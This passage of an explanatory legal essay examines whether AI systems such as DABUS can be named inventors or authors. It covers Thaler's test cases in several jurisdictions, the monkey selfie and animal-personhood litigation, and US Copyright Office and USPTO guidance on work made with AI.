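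He did not explain why tangibility should matter, but there is a good reason. Two farmers cannot both keep the same calf, so somebody has to own it, whereas any number of people can use an idea at once. Nobody has an exclusive right to a container design until a patent statute creates one, and the same statute determines who receives it, so there is nothing for an older rule of property to allocate.

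The Artificial Inventor Project replies that accession already covers things other than fruit and calves, including bitcoin from a person's mining computers and the goodwill of a business. These examples show that the line between tangible and intangible property is less clear than Kitchin suggested. But neither bitcoin nor goodwill gives its owner a monopoly over an idea. A bitcoin miner, for example, owns particular coins but cannot stop other people from mining.

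The analogy also fits badly with statutes that require title to come from the inventor. The Australian Deputy Commissioner pointed out that fruit belongs to the tree's owner automatically. The tree never owns the fruit first and then transfers it.

Thaler claimed DABUS's inventions both by accession, as the machine's owner, and as the first person to possess them. The two arguments led to the same person only because he was both owner and user. The parties in Australia agreed that he owned the copyright in the DABUS source code and the computer it ran on, and that he paid the running costs. Most people who use an AI system own neither the code nor the computer. If an engineer asked a company's hosted model for a better container, accession would award the invention to the company, or perhaps to whoever owned the data centre, while first possession would favour the engineer.

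### Germany and Switzerland accept a human who used a machine

In *DABUS* (2024), Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, agreed that only a natural person can be an inventor. Until 1936, German patent law favoured the applicant, and courts recognised company inventions that belonged to a firm from the start. That case law lost its basis once the law put the inventor first. The human-only rule therefore developed in disputes about companies, long before anyone proposed a machine inventor. In Switzerland, too, the duty to name the inventor dates from a 1954 law that responded to employed inventors' demand for recognition.

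Thaler asked the German courts to accept one of four versions of the inventor's details:

- DABUS as the inventor, with Thaler's name added as a contact. The court refused.
- No inventor at all. The court refused this too, because it considered it possible and reasonable to name a human.
- Thaler as the inventor, with a sentence in the patent's description stating that an AI had created the invention. The court refused, partly because a reader could not tell whether DABUS was a tool or a rival inventor.
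- Thaler as the inventor, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. The court accepted this.

The last two versions differ by only a few words. In the note, Thaler is the person acting and DABUS is the means. The court called the extra information legally irrelevant. The original German headnotes (Bundesgerichtshof, 2024) use *veranlasst*, which can mean "prompted", "induced" or "caused".

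The court relied on existing German case law, under which a co-inventor's contribution does not have to be inventive in itself. Courts exclude only contributions that had no real influence on the result or that someone made on another person's instructions. Applying this to AI, the court held that it is enough for a human contribution to have "significantly influenced the overall success". It added that, according to current science, no system searches for inventions without any human preparation or influence.

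The argument relies heavily on that last statement, which does not quite prove the point. Somebody always builds a system and switches it on, so there is always a human contribution, but that contribution is not necessarily significant. The court expressly left open whether manufacturing or owning a system is enough, or whether the inventor must have trained it, started the search or selected from its results.

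Commentators sometimes overstate what the ruling decided. Foley & Lardner's *German High Court Rules AI-Generated Inventions Can Receive Patent Protection* is accurate as long as the reader remembers that the applicant must name a human. The Artificial Inventor Project writes that in Germany an inventor "need only cause an invention to be made". But the court held only that Thaler had completed the form properly and that the office could not check his legal assessment at that stage, and it did not find that he was the inventor.

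Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court, in *B-2532/2024* (2025), also refused to record DABUS as the inventor or to leave the inventor's name out, but it decided that Thaler himself had done enough to count as the inventor. He had supplied data, trained DABUS and received the finished solutions, and the judges found that he had recognised them as patentable before he passed them to his attorneys. They rejected the idea that ownership or investment alone makes someone an inventor. They told the patent office to continue its examination with Thaler named, but charged him five-sixths of the costs because he had won only his third-choice request.

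The court had little evidence for its finding about recognition. It inferred this from Thaler's statement that DABUS had put its results into natural language, "which I then provided to my attorneys". In his European application, Thaler had claimed that DABUS both generated the inventions and identified their novelty. If so, he may have recognised only what was already in the machine's output. The Swiss patent office doubted that DABUS could have worked without further human input, but the judges left the question open because they thought Thaler's known contributions were sufficient.

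### Conceiving an invention and causing one

In American law, the inventor is the person who conceived the invention, meaning the one in whose mind the complete idea took shape. Britain uses a similar test of who devised the inventive concept. Under a causation test, a court asks whose actions brought the invention about.

If a chemist thinks of a new compound and makes it, she is the inventor under both tests. If her assistant mixes the chemicals on her instructions, he is not an inventor under either test, because German law excludes people who merely follow instructions. The tests give different results when a machine produces the idea. If Thaler's account is true, nobody conceived the container, but he caused it by building the system and setting it running.

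A test of causation alone would be too broad. A bank that lent Thaler the money for a computer would count as an inventor of the container, and so would the electricity company. This is why the German judges require significant influence and the Swiss judges exclude investors. Even with these limits, the developer of a model, the firm that supplied the training data and the customer who typed the request might each claim to be a joint inventor, and the German ruling gives little guidance on choosing between them.

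Thaler read DABUS's output after the container design already existed, so his reading cannot have caused the design. The Swiss court still counted his recognition of the result as a contribution, reasoning that patent law is concerned with the result rather than the path to it, and that people can patent accidental discoveries. The analogy to accidental discovery is reasonable, because someone who stumbles on a discovery still has to see what it is. But it credits whoever notices an idea's value rather than whoever produces the idea, and the Swiss judges acknowledged that academic writers disagree about which human contribution should count.

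The main advantage of the German and Swiss approach is that an invention made with AI has an owner, which closes the gap the EPO left. The best reason to be uneasy about the approach comes from the Artificial Inventor Project, even though the project benefits from it. The project argues that taking credit for a machine's work is unfair to human inventors who earned theirs, though it does not wrong the machine. A conception test avoids that unfairness but sometimes finds no inventor at all. Applicants can escape that result by exaggerating their own part, since the British and German patent offices and the EPO do not normally check.

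### One container under four laws

Suppose Thaler files the container application again in four patent offices. He tells each one that he built and trained DABUS, gave it no particular problem to solve, read its description of the container and sent it to his attorneys.

In the United States, a patent application must name an individual, who must swear to being an original inventor. When Thaler named DABUS in 2019, the office treated the application as incomplete. Naming himself would complete the form, but he maintains that he contributed nothing to the conception, so he could not truthfully swear to being an inventor, as a patent requires.

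In the United Kingdom, Stephen Thaler has sixteen months to identify the person he believes to be the inventor and, if that is not himself, to say how he acquired the right to the patent. If he names DABUS, the law treats the application as withdrawn. He could name himself if he believed that he had devised the container using DABUS as a tool. Saying that he caused the invention is not enough, and the patent office and the High Court rejected his later applications, which relied on that claim.

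In Germany, Stephen Thaler should name himself as the inventor and may add that he prompted DABUS to generate the invention. He should not also ask to credit the machine in the description. The patent office then examines whether the food container is new and inventive, and someone else could still argue later that Thaler is not the true inventor.

The European Patent Office (EPO) requires an application to give the inventor's surname, given name and address, and to state how the applicant acquired the right to the patent if the applicant is not the inventor. It refuses Stephen Thaler's application if he names his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor, or if he names nobody and relies on owning the machine. A remark about owners and users by its board of appeal in 2021 suggested that Thaler could name himself, but his later attempt failed.

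A European patent can cover Germany, so Thaler can apply to either the German or the European patent office to protect the same container there. His chance of success depends on which office he chooses.

### Results by country

South Africa granted a patent in July 2021 with DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the owner. Its patent office checks only formalities, not whether an invention is new or inventive. The Artificial Inventor Project stresses that the inventor's name is one of those formalities, so the office did accept DABUS on the point in dispute. But no court ruled on what "inventor" means, and foreign judges have given the grant no weight. In Britain, the inventions passed a first check on their substance, but the applications failed over the named inventor.

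The project's list, last updated on 6 March 2026, has five countries where Thaler has lost but an appeal is pending. Japan is no longer among them, because its Intellectual Property High Court ruled against him in January 2025 and he has no further appeal. Israel also refused the application, even though it is one of the countries that do not require applicants to disclose an inventor.

| Patent system | Result | Position in March 2026 | Source |
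|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Granted in 2021, DABUS named | In force as a grant without substantive examination | The Artificial Inventor Project |
| Germany | Thaler accepted on the form, 2024 | Back with the patent office for examination | Federal Court of Justice; The Artificial Inventor Project |
| Switzerland | Thaler accepted as inventor, 2025 | Patent office did not appeal | Bundesverwaltungsgericht; The Artificial Inventor Project |
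| United States | Refused, 2022 | Final | U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit |
| United Kingdom | Refused, 2023 | Final; later applications naming Thaler also failed | Kitchin; The Artificial Inventor Project |
| European Patent Office | Refused, 2021 | Final; later application naming Thaler also failed | EPO; The Artificial Inventor Project |
| Australia | Accepted in 2021, reversed in 2022 | Final | Federal Court of Australia |
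| Japan | Refused, 2025 | Final | The Artificial Inventor Project |
| Israel, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia | Refused | Final | The Artificial Inventor Project |
| South Korea | Refused; Seoul High Court ruled in May 2024 | Appeal pending | The Artificial Inventor Project |
| Canada | Refused by the Commissioner of Patents | Appeal pending | The Artificial Inventor Project |
| China | Refused | Before the Beijing Intellectual Property Court | The Artificial Inventor Project |
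| New Zealand | Refused; High Court ruled in March 2023 | Permission to appeal granted | The Artificial Inventor Project |
| Brazil | Refused | Appeal pending | The Artificial Inventor Project |
| India, Singapore | No decision | Awaiting first examination | The Artificial Inventor Project |

India's patent office had not examined the application by March, and in September 2026 Singh and colleagues still described a human inventor as a requirement of Indian law. A win in any of the remaining countries would apply only in that country. Stark explained why when Thaler cited the South African patent in the United States, writing that the foreign office "was not interpreting our Patent Act".

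## How did the way the cases were built limit what they decided?

Thaler told the patent offices that no human had devised the container or the light, and in every DABUS ruling the offices and courts accepted this without checking it. Lawyers call this a conceded fact, meaning one that a party accepts or asserts and the court relies on without testing.

Ryan Abbott, the law professor who represents Thaler and leads the Artificial Inventor Project, designed the cases. In 2016, two years before Thaler filed anything, Abbott published the argument that a computer could be an inventor under existing patent law. In evidence to a US Senate subcommittee, Abbott (2023) described the project as a series of test cases, run without charge in the United States and 17 other jurisdictions. He wanted them to promote discussion of AI and to produce guidance on whether anyone can protect what AI makes.

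The question of whether an AI system can be an inventor rarely reaches a judge unless someone sets out to raise it. People had claimed since the 1980s to hold patents on inventions that an AI system generated, Abbott wrote in 2019, but none had disclosed the system's role in the application, and some said their attorneys had advised them to name themselves as inventors. An applicant who only wants a patent has good reason to do that, so getting a ruling required someone to disclose the system's role voluntarily.

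### What Thaler conceded

In his statement to the British patent office, Thaler said that a person might count as the inventor of a machine's output by building the program to solve a particular problem, choosing its data skilfully, or noticing that the output was inventive. He said none of these applied to the container, because nobody had built DABUS for this problem, it had received only general training, and the machine itself had identified the idea as new.

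Kitchin accepted this account because the patent office had no power to check it. He stressed that whether DABUS had really created the inventions had "never been investigated". He added that Thaler had never claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS "as a highly sophisticated tool", and that if he had, the outcome "might well have been different". In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), Michael Tappin, a barrister sitting as a deputy High Court judge, had to apply these remarks to Thaler himself.

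Lord Justice Birss had been blunter in the Court of Appeal. According to ITPro's *AI cannot be the inventor of patents, UK court rules*, he called Thaler "an obsessive" who could have avoided all these problems by putting his own name on the form. The law firm Burges Salmon pointed out that the dispute would then have been less likely to become a test case.

LSJ's *Key decisions* reports that the Australian appeal proceeded on six agreed facts about AI systems, DABUS and Thaler, and that the Commissioner of Patents complained of Justice Beach going beyond the evidence in his own findings. The Federal Court of Australia recorded the parties' agreement that DABUS had carried out the process that produced the invention, a container. The judges observed that nobody had explored whether the container had a human inventor, so that question remained undecided. If someone had raised it, the judges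 might have had to consider the significance of Thaler owning the software and the computer and paying to run them. The High Court of Australia refused Thaler a further appeal because it did not think his case was a suitable vehicle for deciding the questions of principle. The agreed facts had probably made the case one-sided, since nobody was arguing that Thaler was the inventor.

Thaler lost an argument in the Creativity Machine case because he waived it, meaning he did not raise it in time. He had told the Copyright Office that an AI made the picture autonomously, and claimed only in court that he had directed it. Judge Howell answered that, on "the record designed by plaintiff from the outset", the case raised only the question of whether a picture that a computer generates autonomously can have a copyright.

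He could still have argued on appeal that Howell was wrong to find a waiver. But his opening brief said only, in one sentence, that she had misunderstood the record. The D.C. Circuit held that this was too little to preserve the point, so his best fallback argument failed on procedural grounds in both courts.

The concessions hurt Thaler much more than they hurt other applicants. In *AI cannot be an inventor!*, the British law firm Cripps interpreted the Supreme Court's ruling to mean that Parliament must change the law before anyone can patent an invention made "solely by machines". Few applicants will describe their work that way. An applicant who can point to her own contribution can argue that Thaler's defeats do not apply to her.

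### Changing the facts afterwards

On 22 December 2023, two days after Kitchin's judgment, Thaler named himself as the inventor in divisional applications in Britain and at the European Patent Office. An applicant splits a divisional application off from an earlier one to keep its filing date. Thaler attached a nearly identical addendum to each form, stating that DABUS had conceived the invention independently and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria".

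The British office refused the new form, and Tappin dismissed Thaler's appeal in September 2025. Thaler said that his understanding of the law had changed, but not his view of the facts. Tappin found this odd, because the Supreme Court had only confirmed that a machine cannot be an inventor and had not changed what makes a person one. He was willing to assume that Thaler's belief had changed, and looked only at what Thaler had filed that December.

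Kitchin had allowed officials to reject a statement that is "obviously defective". Tappin gave the example of an applicant who names himself and a Dr X as inventors, but then writes that Dr X devised the invention and that he employs Dr X, so an official can see the mistake from the applicant's own words. Tappin thought the addendum made Thaler's statement defective in the same way, since it identified DABUS as the deviser and left Thaler no contribution that could make him even a co-inventor.

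Thaler relied on an exchange during the Supreme Court hearing. Kitchin had asked whether the office would have objected if Thaler had simply named himself at the start. Stuart Baran, the office's barrister, said it would have done nothing, because it does not ask whether the named person was really the inventor and does not even check the electoral roll. Tappin agreed, but Thaler had not simply named himself.

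Thaler had also filed the new application too late. Tappin held that a British application lapses when the deadline for naming an inventor passes, not when an official later rules on it. The parent application had therefore lapsed in June 2021, almost eleven months before Thaler split the new one from it, and he had spent those months defending DABUS. The new application lost its 2018 date, and because the parent had already been published, the office could probably have refused the container as no longer new. Filling in the form correctly would not have solved this problem. In November 2025 the High Court refused Thaler permission to appeal, though he could still ask the Court of Appeal.

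Earlier in the same application to the European Patent Office, Thaler had argued that the machine's owner should hold the patent because AI systems cannot own rights. He had also said that he could not identify an inventor without DABUS, according to the office's refusal (European Patent Office, 2024). He then offered the appeal board five ways of naming himself, and the board rejected them all (European Patent Office, *Designation of inventor/DABUS*, 2026).

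The board reasoned that inventing with AI always needs some human input or influence, so an applicant can in principle name a person whose contribution helped to cause the invention. It relied on the German and Swiss rulings that had accepted Thaler as the inventor. This reasoning favours other applicants, but the board also held that a designation must be clear and consistent, because the inventor's identity determines who has the right to the patent.

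Thaler's first version failed because of the addendum. In the next two versions, which differed only in the patent's description, he wrote that he "had caused" DABUS to conceive the invention. The board objected that "conceive" still made DABUS look like the inventor, as did his remark that DABUS had recognised the invention as new. The board called that recognition "the core work of an inventor".

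The fourth version used the German sentence that the Federal Court of Justice had accepted in 2024, but it failed because the European form differs from the German one. The European form is for applicants who are not the sole inventor, so the extra words left it unclear whether the machine was also an inventor. The German form also covers sole inventors, and Thaler had stated on it that the applicant was the inventor.

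Thaler's fifth version contained only his name. He submitted it on 12 January 2026, less than four weeks before the board's hearing, and the board refused to consider it because he could have filed it much earlier. At the 2024 hearing before the examiners, the chairman had twice invited him to submit a new version, but he declined both times and asked for a decision on all the remaining objections. This suggests he was campaigning for rulings more than trying to get a patent.

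The board never decided the simplest question, whether Thaler's name alone would have been enough. Its encouraging remarks about human inventors were not necessary to the result, and one European board does not have to follow another. Thaler may eventually get an answer, since Just Patent Law (2026) reports that he has filed another divisional application.

### Abbott's defence

Abbott has always denied that the project seeks rights for machines. In *Intervention for the Second Session of the WIPO Conversation*, addressed to the UN's intellectual property agency, Abbott (2020) argued for naming an AI system as the inventor so that the public knows how an invention came about and people do not take credit for work they have not done. He told the Senate that it would be undesirable for an AI to be a legal person or to own property.

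Thaler also argued to Tappin that the office should not treat him worse for being open. Tappin accepted that an applicant who named himself as the inventor and kept quiet about the AI would have met no objection. This concession is the best evidence for Abbott's complaint that the present system rewards applicants for staying silent about AI. Tappin suggested that a rule requiring applicants to disclose that an AI generated the invention might be worth considering, but said this was not a matter for him.

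One reply is that an applicant can be candid without naming the machine as the inventor, because the rest of the application can explain how the invention arose. The European board made the same point in 2021. This reply is not entirely fair to Thaler, who told the later board that nobody had shown applicants how to mention AI without undermining their own claim to be the inventor. But he did much more than mention it. He wrote that he was not an inventor by the usual criteria, whereas a shorter note in Germany caused no trouble.

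The more serious objection is that Thaler's candour matters only if his account is true, and nobody has tested it. The German and European judges doubted that any invention comes about without human influence. Thaler also changed his emphasis when it suited him, as he did over the Creativity Machine's picture. Both of his accounts could be true, but a court would have needed evidence of what he did to find out how the picture was made.

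### PETA tries to cancel a ruling

PETA tried to limit what its case decided after the judges had heard the appeal. The hearing in July 2017 went badly, and PETA settled with Slater within a couple of months. It then asked the Ninth Circuit to dismiss Naruto's appeal and cancel the trial judge's ruling (vacatur). PETA said Naruto was not a party to the settlement, although all the claims in the lawsuit were his.

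The usual obstacle to having a ruling cancelled after a settlement is *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1994. A bank had lost a bankruptcy dispute with a shopping-mall partnership, settled it while the Supreme Court was considering the case, and asked the justices to cancel the ruling against it. They refused because a party that loses and then settles has chosen to give up its appeal, so it cannot normally have the ruling cancelled. Courts are more willing to cancel a ruling when an accident ends the case, such as the death of an animal in a dispute about its confinement. The justices also left room for exceptional circumstances, and a trial judge may still cancel his own ruling after weighing the interests on both sides.

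The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked to be heard against PETA. In *Proposed Brief of Amicus Curiae Competitive Enterprise Institute*, its lawyer, Frank (2017), objected that PETA could not claim to be Naruto's next friend and then cast doubt on its own status to erase a defeat. He quoted Judge Frank Easterbrook's statement from an earlier case that a precedent "is not the parties' property". The institute also wanted the ruling to deter PETA from similar lawsuits.

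PETA's lawyer, Schwarz (2017), answered in *Appellant's Opposition to Motion of the Competitive Enterprise Institute* that vacating the trial judge's ruling would take nothing from the public, because the ruling did not bind other courts and lawyers could still cite it afterward. If the ruling stood, Schwarz argued, it would bind only Naruto, which would be unjust if PETA had never been entitled to speak for him. Schwarz also noted that Judge Bea had asked at the hearing why the court should not vacate the ruling.

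In April 2018 the Ninth Circuit refused to dismiss the appeal in the monkey selfie case. According to Techdirt's *We Interrupt Today's News With An Update From The Monkey Selfie Case*, the judges said that both sides had fully argued the case and that a decision would guide lower courts. They also wanted to stop litigants from "manipulating precedent in a way that suits their institutional preferences". Ten days later they ruled against Naruto, the monkey.

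In the footnote that called Naruto an "unwitting pawn", Bea wrote that PETA seemed to have abandoned him to prevent a decision that would hurt its own interests. He wondered whether the macaque might sue PETA for this. PETA's lawyer suggested at the hearing that it could still add facts about its relationship with Naruto, but PETA had given up that chance by promising not to amend the complaint, apparently to get a quicker appeal. The judges held it to that promise. They also awarded PETA's opponents their legal fees for the appeal.

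PETA's appeal left it worse off. The trial judge's ruling against it bound no other court, but the appellate opinion binds federal trial judges across the western states. The opinion did preserve the 2004 ruling on constitutional standing.

It is hard to say what PETA owed Naruto. A human client can tell a lawyer whether to settle, even if the lawyer would rather fight for a principle or end the case. Naruto could not instruct PETA in this way, which was Judge Smith's worry about letting an organisation sue for an animal.

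### How the Nonhuman Rights Project chose its cases

The Nonhuman Rights Project shaped its cases mainly before filing them. Steven Wise and his colleagues spent years comparing state laws, and they preferred state courts because judges there can often develop the common law themselves. They chose chimpanzees and elephants because scientists could testify to the animals' memory, planning and self-awareness, which supported the argument from autonomy.

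In December 2013, the Nonhuman Rights Project filed cases for the chimpanzees Tommy, Kiko, and Hercules and Leo within days of each other, in three New York counties under three different appeals courts. If one appeals court ruled against the group, the others could still disagree. The group later tried something similar for Happy, an elephant in the Bronx. The appeals court there had already ruled against chimpanzees, so the group filed in Orleans County in western New York, where the appeals court had refused to free Kiko without deciding whether a chimpanzee could be a person. A judge moved Happy's case to the Bronx anyway.

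Happy's lawyers made no claim under welfare law and offered little evidence about Happy herself, which left the judges few narrow grounds on which to help her. A petition about a lonely elephant in a particular enclosure might have produced a ruling about that enclosure. Instead, the majority decided that habeas corpus does not protect animals at all. Choosing the most impressive animals also made a loss affect more animals, because a court that refuses to help an elephant who recognises herself in a mirror is unlikely to help a pig.

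A state court's reading of its own law does not bind other states, so the Project could file new cases elsewhere. After New York ruled against Happy, the Project filed in Colorado, Hawaiʻi, Michigan and Pennsylvania. But judges in those states can still consider the New York opinions, as the Colorado justices did.

### Do test cases make bad law?

In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that judges who make law while settling a dispute have one vivid set of facts in front of them and tend to assume that later disputes will be similar. If the first dispute is unusual, they may write a rule that fits ordinary ones badly. Test cases increase this risk because lawyers choose the facts for their effect on a judge.

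Thaler's cases mostly avoided the problem. An applicant who insists that he contributed nothing is very unusual, but Kitchin and Millett noticed this and said which questions they were leaving open. The macaque's case is a better example of what Schauer feared. PETA had no relationship with Naruto, and Bea used those facts to declare that no animal can have a next friend unless Congress authorizes it. A vet who has nursed an injured animal for years would be a much better representative, but she would face the same rule. She could argue that Bea's statement was a passing remark, since Naruto lost on other grounds.

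Douglas NeJaime, another legal scholar, was more hopeful about failed lawsuits in *Winning Through Losing* (2011). He argued that advocates can use a defeat to rally supporters, define what their organisation stands for, and show legislators and the public that the law must change. He drew on both gay rights and conservative Christian lawyers. In a familiar example, the US Supreme Court upheld a law against gay sex in 1986, campaigners turned to state courts and legislatures, and the Court reversed itself in 2003.

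NeJaime's argument depends on what the losers do next and on whether anyone with power responds. The Stony Brook chimpanzees, Hercules and Leo, show how difficult this is to measure. They lost in court in 2015 but moved to a sanctuary in 2018. By then their owner, a research centre in Louisiana, had decided to retire all its chimpanzees after the federal government tightened its rules on research with them. The lawsuit drew a great deal of attention to Hercules and Leo, but they might have left the laboratory anyway.

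### Did the DABUS cases change anything?

In *Patenting AI-Generated Inventions*, submitted to a national assessment of British research in 2021, the University of Surrey, Abbott's employer, credited the DABUS test cases with new policies in Britain, Europe and the United States, and with "laws being changed". Universities write these statements to win funding, so they have a reason to overstate their impact. This one names no statute that a legislature had amended because of DABUS. It counts the refusals themselves as impact, on the ground that they gave businesses certainty.

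The university had better evidence that the cases influenced official debate. When the British patent office rejected DABUS in 2019, its hearing officer wrote that the existing system did not cater for inventions by AI and called for wider debate. The office consulted the public in September 2020, drawing on the DABUS applications in several of its questions. The American patent office and the UN agency also ran consultations after Thaler filed. In a 2019 speech, Kitchin praised one of Abbott's "many interesting papers", four years before he wrote the judgment against Abbott's client.

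Debate did not lead to the change Abbott wanted. The British office decided not to change the law on inventors, partly to stay in line with other countries, according to Slaughter and May's *UK Supreme Court confirms that AI cannot be an inventor*. In Australia, the appeal judges said lawmakers should consider the question with some urgency, according to Allens' *Australia clarifies its position on AI inventorship* (2022).

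In February 2024 the American patent office issued guidance, since replaced, that a person who uses AI can be an inventor if he or she "significantly contributed" to the invention. The guidance started from the ruling against Thaler that an inventor must be human. But President Biden had ordered the guidance the previous October, when generative AI was already in wide use, and the office would surely have had to address the question without the DABUS cases. They probably brought the discussion forward by a few years and gave officials a concrete example.

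### Publicity and precedent

Newspapers covered Thaler's early successes widely, but judges have mostly relied on his defeats. *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025), a post on the intellectual property law blog IPKat, called the significance of the South African grant "overblown". When the European board held again in 2026 that a machine cannot be an inventor, it cited eleven national rulings from seven countries, all from Thaler's litigation.

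Courts have relied on the animal cases for even longer. The Colorado justices applied Fletcher's clear-statement rule to elephants in 2025, twenty-one years after the whales lost. In the same year, Millett cited the macaque's case against the Creativity Machine, writing that the Ninth Circuit had "strongly implied" that authors must be human. This stretched the earlier ruling, since Abbott had written in 2019 that the macaque's case left the human authorship requirement untested. Millett would have had no appellate opinion in that case to cite if the Ninth Circuit had let PETA withdraw.

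If a refusal depends on a statute's wording, a legislature could overturn it with a short amendment, unless a constitutional rule prevents that. Judges also sometimes abandon a reason but reach the same result, as they did between Tommy's case and the Colorado elephants' case.

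## What is decided when a person and a machine both contribute?

Very few people who use AI claim, as Thaler did, to have contributed nothing. A novelist asks a chatbot to tighten a chapter, or an engineer redraws the best of twenty brackets that a model proposed. Judge Millett expressly did not rule on such mixed work, and Thaler could not raise the issue because he had waived the claim that he directed his machine. Most of the American rules therefore come from the two agencies that examine copyright and patent applications. The Copyright Office protects the parts a person made and does not consider written instructions alone enough for protection. The patent office asks whether a person had the complete invention in mind, however much the machine suggested.

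### What the Copyright Office counts

In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office wrote in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* that copyright can protect AI output "only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements". Expressive elements are the choices that give a work its particular form, such as the pose of a figure or the order of the words, and do not include the idea behind the work. The Office had asked for public comments in 2023 and received more than 10,000, about half of them on whether copyright can cover AI output, according to the law firm Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*.

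People can use AI as an aid without losing copyright in their work. A film studio that uses it to remove a crowd from a shot, for example, still owns the film. Authorship is harder to decide when someone makes a picture by typing a prompt, which is a written instruction to the system. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes how the US Copyright Office asked an image generator for a cat in spectacles and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The system determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and added clothes under the robe and an out-of-place human hand. The Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author.

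The cat example is limited evidence, because a user who had specified the breed, colouring and pose would have left the system less to decide. The Office also limited its conclusion to the technology then generally available. It rejected the argument that repeatedly revising a prompt makes a difference. In its view, each revision is like rolling the dice again, giving the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them. Some commenters had pointed to Jackson Pollock, who could not control where every drop of paint landed. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and applied the paint with his own movements.

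A person can contribute more than prompts. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a picture by hand, had an AI system render it realistically, and registered the result as *Rose Enigma*. The registration covers the parts of the drawing that remain visible in the output. The Copyright Office also recognizes copyright in a person's changes to generated material and in how they select and arrange it.

### A comic book, a slice of cheese and a space opera

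Kashtanova had already tested the last of these rules with *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. The Office registered the whole book in September 2022. After learning from Kashtanova's social media posts where the pictures came from, it replaced the registration with a narrower one in February 2023. According to Mills, the text and arrangement were protected by copyright, but the AI-generated images were not. Kashtanova had retouched one character's lips, but the Office thought the change too slight to matter. Anyone may therefore copy a single picture from the book, but not reprint the whole book.

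The Copyright Office did register *A Single Piece of American Cheese* on 30 January 2025, the day after it published its report, although a machine generated every part of the picture. Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-software company Invoke, generated a starting image, marked areas of it, had the system redo each one, and chose which versions to keep. He made about 35 such edits. The Office refused him at first, but registered the picture after he sent a time-lapse recording of the work. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the generated material, much as an editor can own the choice and order of poems in an anthology without owning the poems.

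Keirsey's 35 edits earned a copyright when hundreds of prompts for *Zarya* did not, because he decided what went where within one picture and the recording let the Office see him do it. That distinction is sensible, but the protection is thin, because a rival could probably copy the melting cheese into another picture.

Jason Allen wants copyright in all of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, including what Midjourney made. He wrote at least 624 prompts to get the picture from Midjourney, edited it in Photoshop and enlarged it with another AI tool. It won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The US Copyright Office was willing to consider registering the Photoshop edits if he disclaimed Midjourney's contribution. He refused, and the Office's Review Board turned him down in September 2023.

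Allen sued in federal court in Colorado the following year. According to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, he asked the judge on 25 August 2025 to decide the case without a trial, and the law professor Edward Lee filed a brief supporting him in September. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen compares his use of Midjourney to a photographer's use of a camera, and that the Office answers that he is claiming expression Midjourney created. Allen filed his reply on 16 January 2026. Judge William Martinez does not seem to have ruled by early December.

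Allen claims that the person who directs an AI system is the author of its output, an argument Thaler raised too late. The photography cases help Allen a good deal because, as Abbott argued for Thaler, they protect even lucky shots. The Office has a better comparison, a client who commissions a painting. The painter is normally the author, however long the client's instructions, because the painter decides how the picture will look. But when a client loses that argument, the painter holds the copyright, whereas if Allen loses, nobody does, at least in the parts that Midjourney made.

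Judge Martinez could avoid the question. Allen refused to disclaim anything, so a court could uphold the Office simply because he claimed too much.

### Who conceived an invention that a model suggested?

American patent law has no equivalent of the narrower registration for *Zarya*. A person must have conceived each invention that a patent claims, or the patent on it is invalid. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has explained twice in two years how its examiners should apply this rule to work done with AI.

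The US Patent and Trademark Office's (USPTO) February 2024 guidance borrowed a test that courts use to decide whether several people are joint inventors, known as the *Pannu* factors after a 1998 case. Each person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, the contribution must not be trivial compared with the whole invention, and it must go beyond explaining what experts already know. The USPTO applied the test even to one person working alone with an AI system. Giving the system a problem was generally not enough to make someone an inventor, and neither was owning or supervising it. In one of the agency's examples, two engineers who merely asked an AI system to design a part for a remote-controlled car were not inventors, but they could become inventors by experimenting with the design and changing it.

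The USPTO withdrew all of this in *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025). It reasoned that an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor, and that the *Pannu* factors apply only among humans. Examiners should instead ask whether the person working with the AI system conceived the invention, meaning formed "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The idea must be so clear that anyone with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research. The USPTO wrote that AI systems "may provide services and generate ideas" but remain tools, like laboratory equipment or a research database.

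Rich and Borella (2025) argue on the patent law blog *Patent Docs* that the law did not change, because both versions rest on the same court decisions. They think the new version reflects a change of administration and encourages examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

That is probably right about the agency's intentions, but the wording could be read as stricter. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a coating that resists salt water and receives a complete formula. Under the 2024 test she had to make a significant contribution, and choosing the problem did not count as one. Under the 2025 test she must have the complete idea in her mind, which she does once she has read the formula. Someone who learns a finished invention from another person has not conceived it, but the USPTO does not explain whether the same is true when the source is a tool. It cites an 1853 ruling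 that Samuel Morse, the telegraph inventor, lost no credit by taking advice from scientists, but those scientists had not given him a complete invention.

The guidance's section on plants supports the opposite conclusion. A person who wants a patent on a new variety must have helped to create it, not merely noticed that it was unusual. In 2012 the Federal Circuit refused patents on two oak trees because the applicant had found them already growing. If a formula from a model is like those trees, the chemist has not invented it. The Swiss court that accepted Thaler as an inventor, partly because he had recognised the value of DABUS's output, would presumably treat her more favourably. So might the German judges, who ask only whether a human contribution significantly influenced the result.

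The guidance binds examiners, not courts. A judge hearing a dispute over the coating will apply the conception test directly and might look closely at how the chemist got the formula.

### Protection in China and a co-author in Canada

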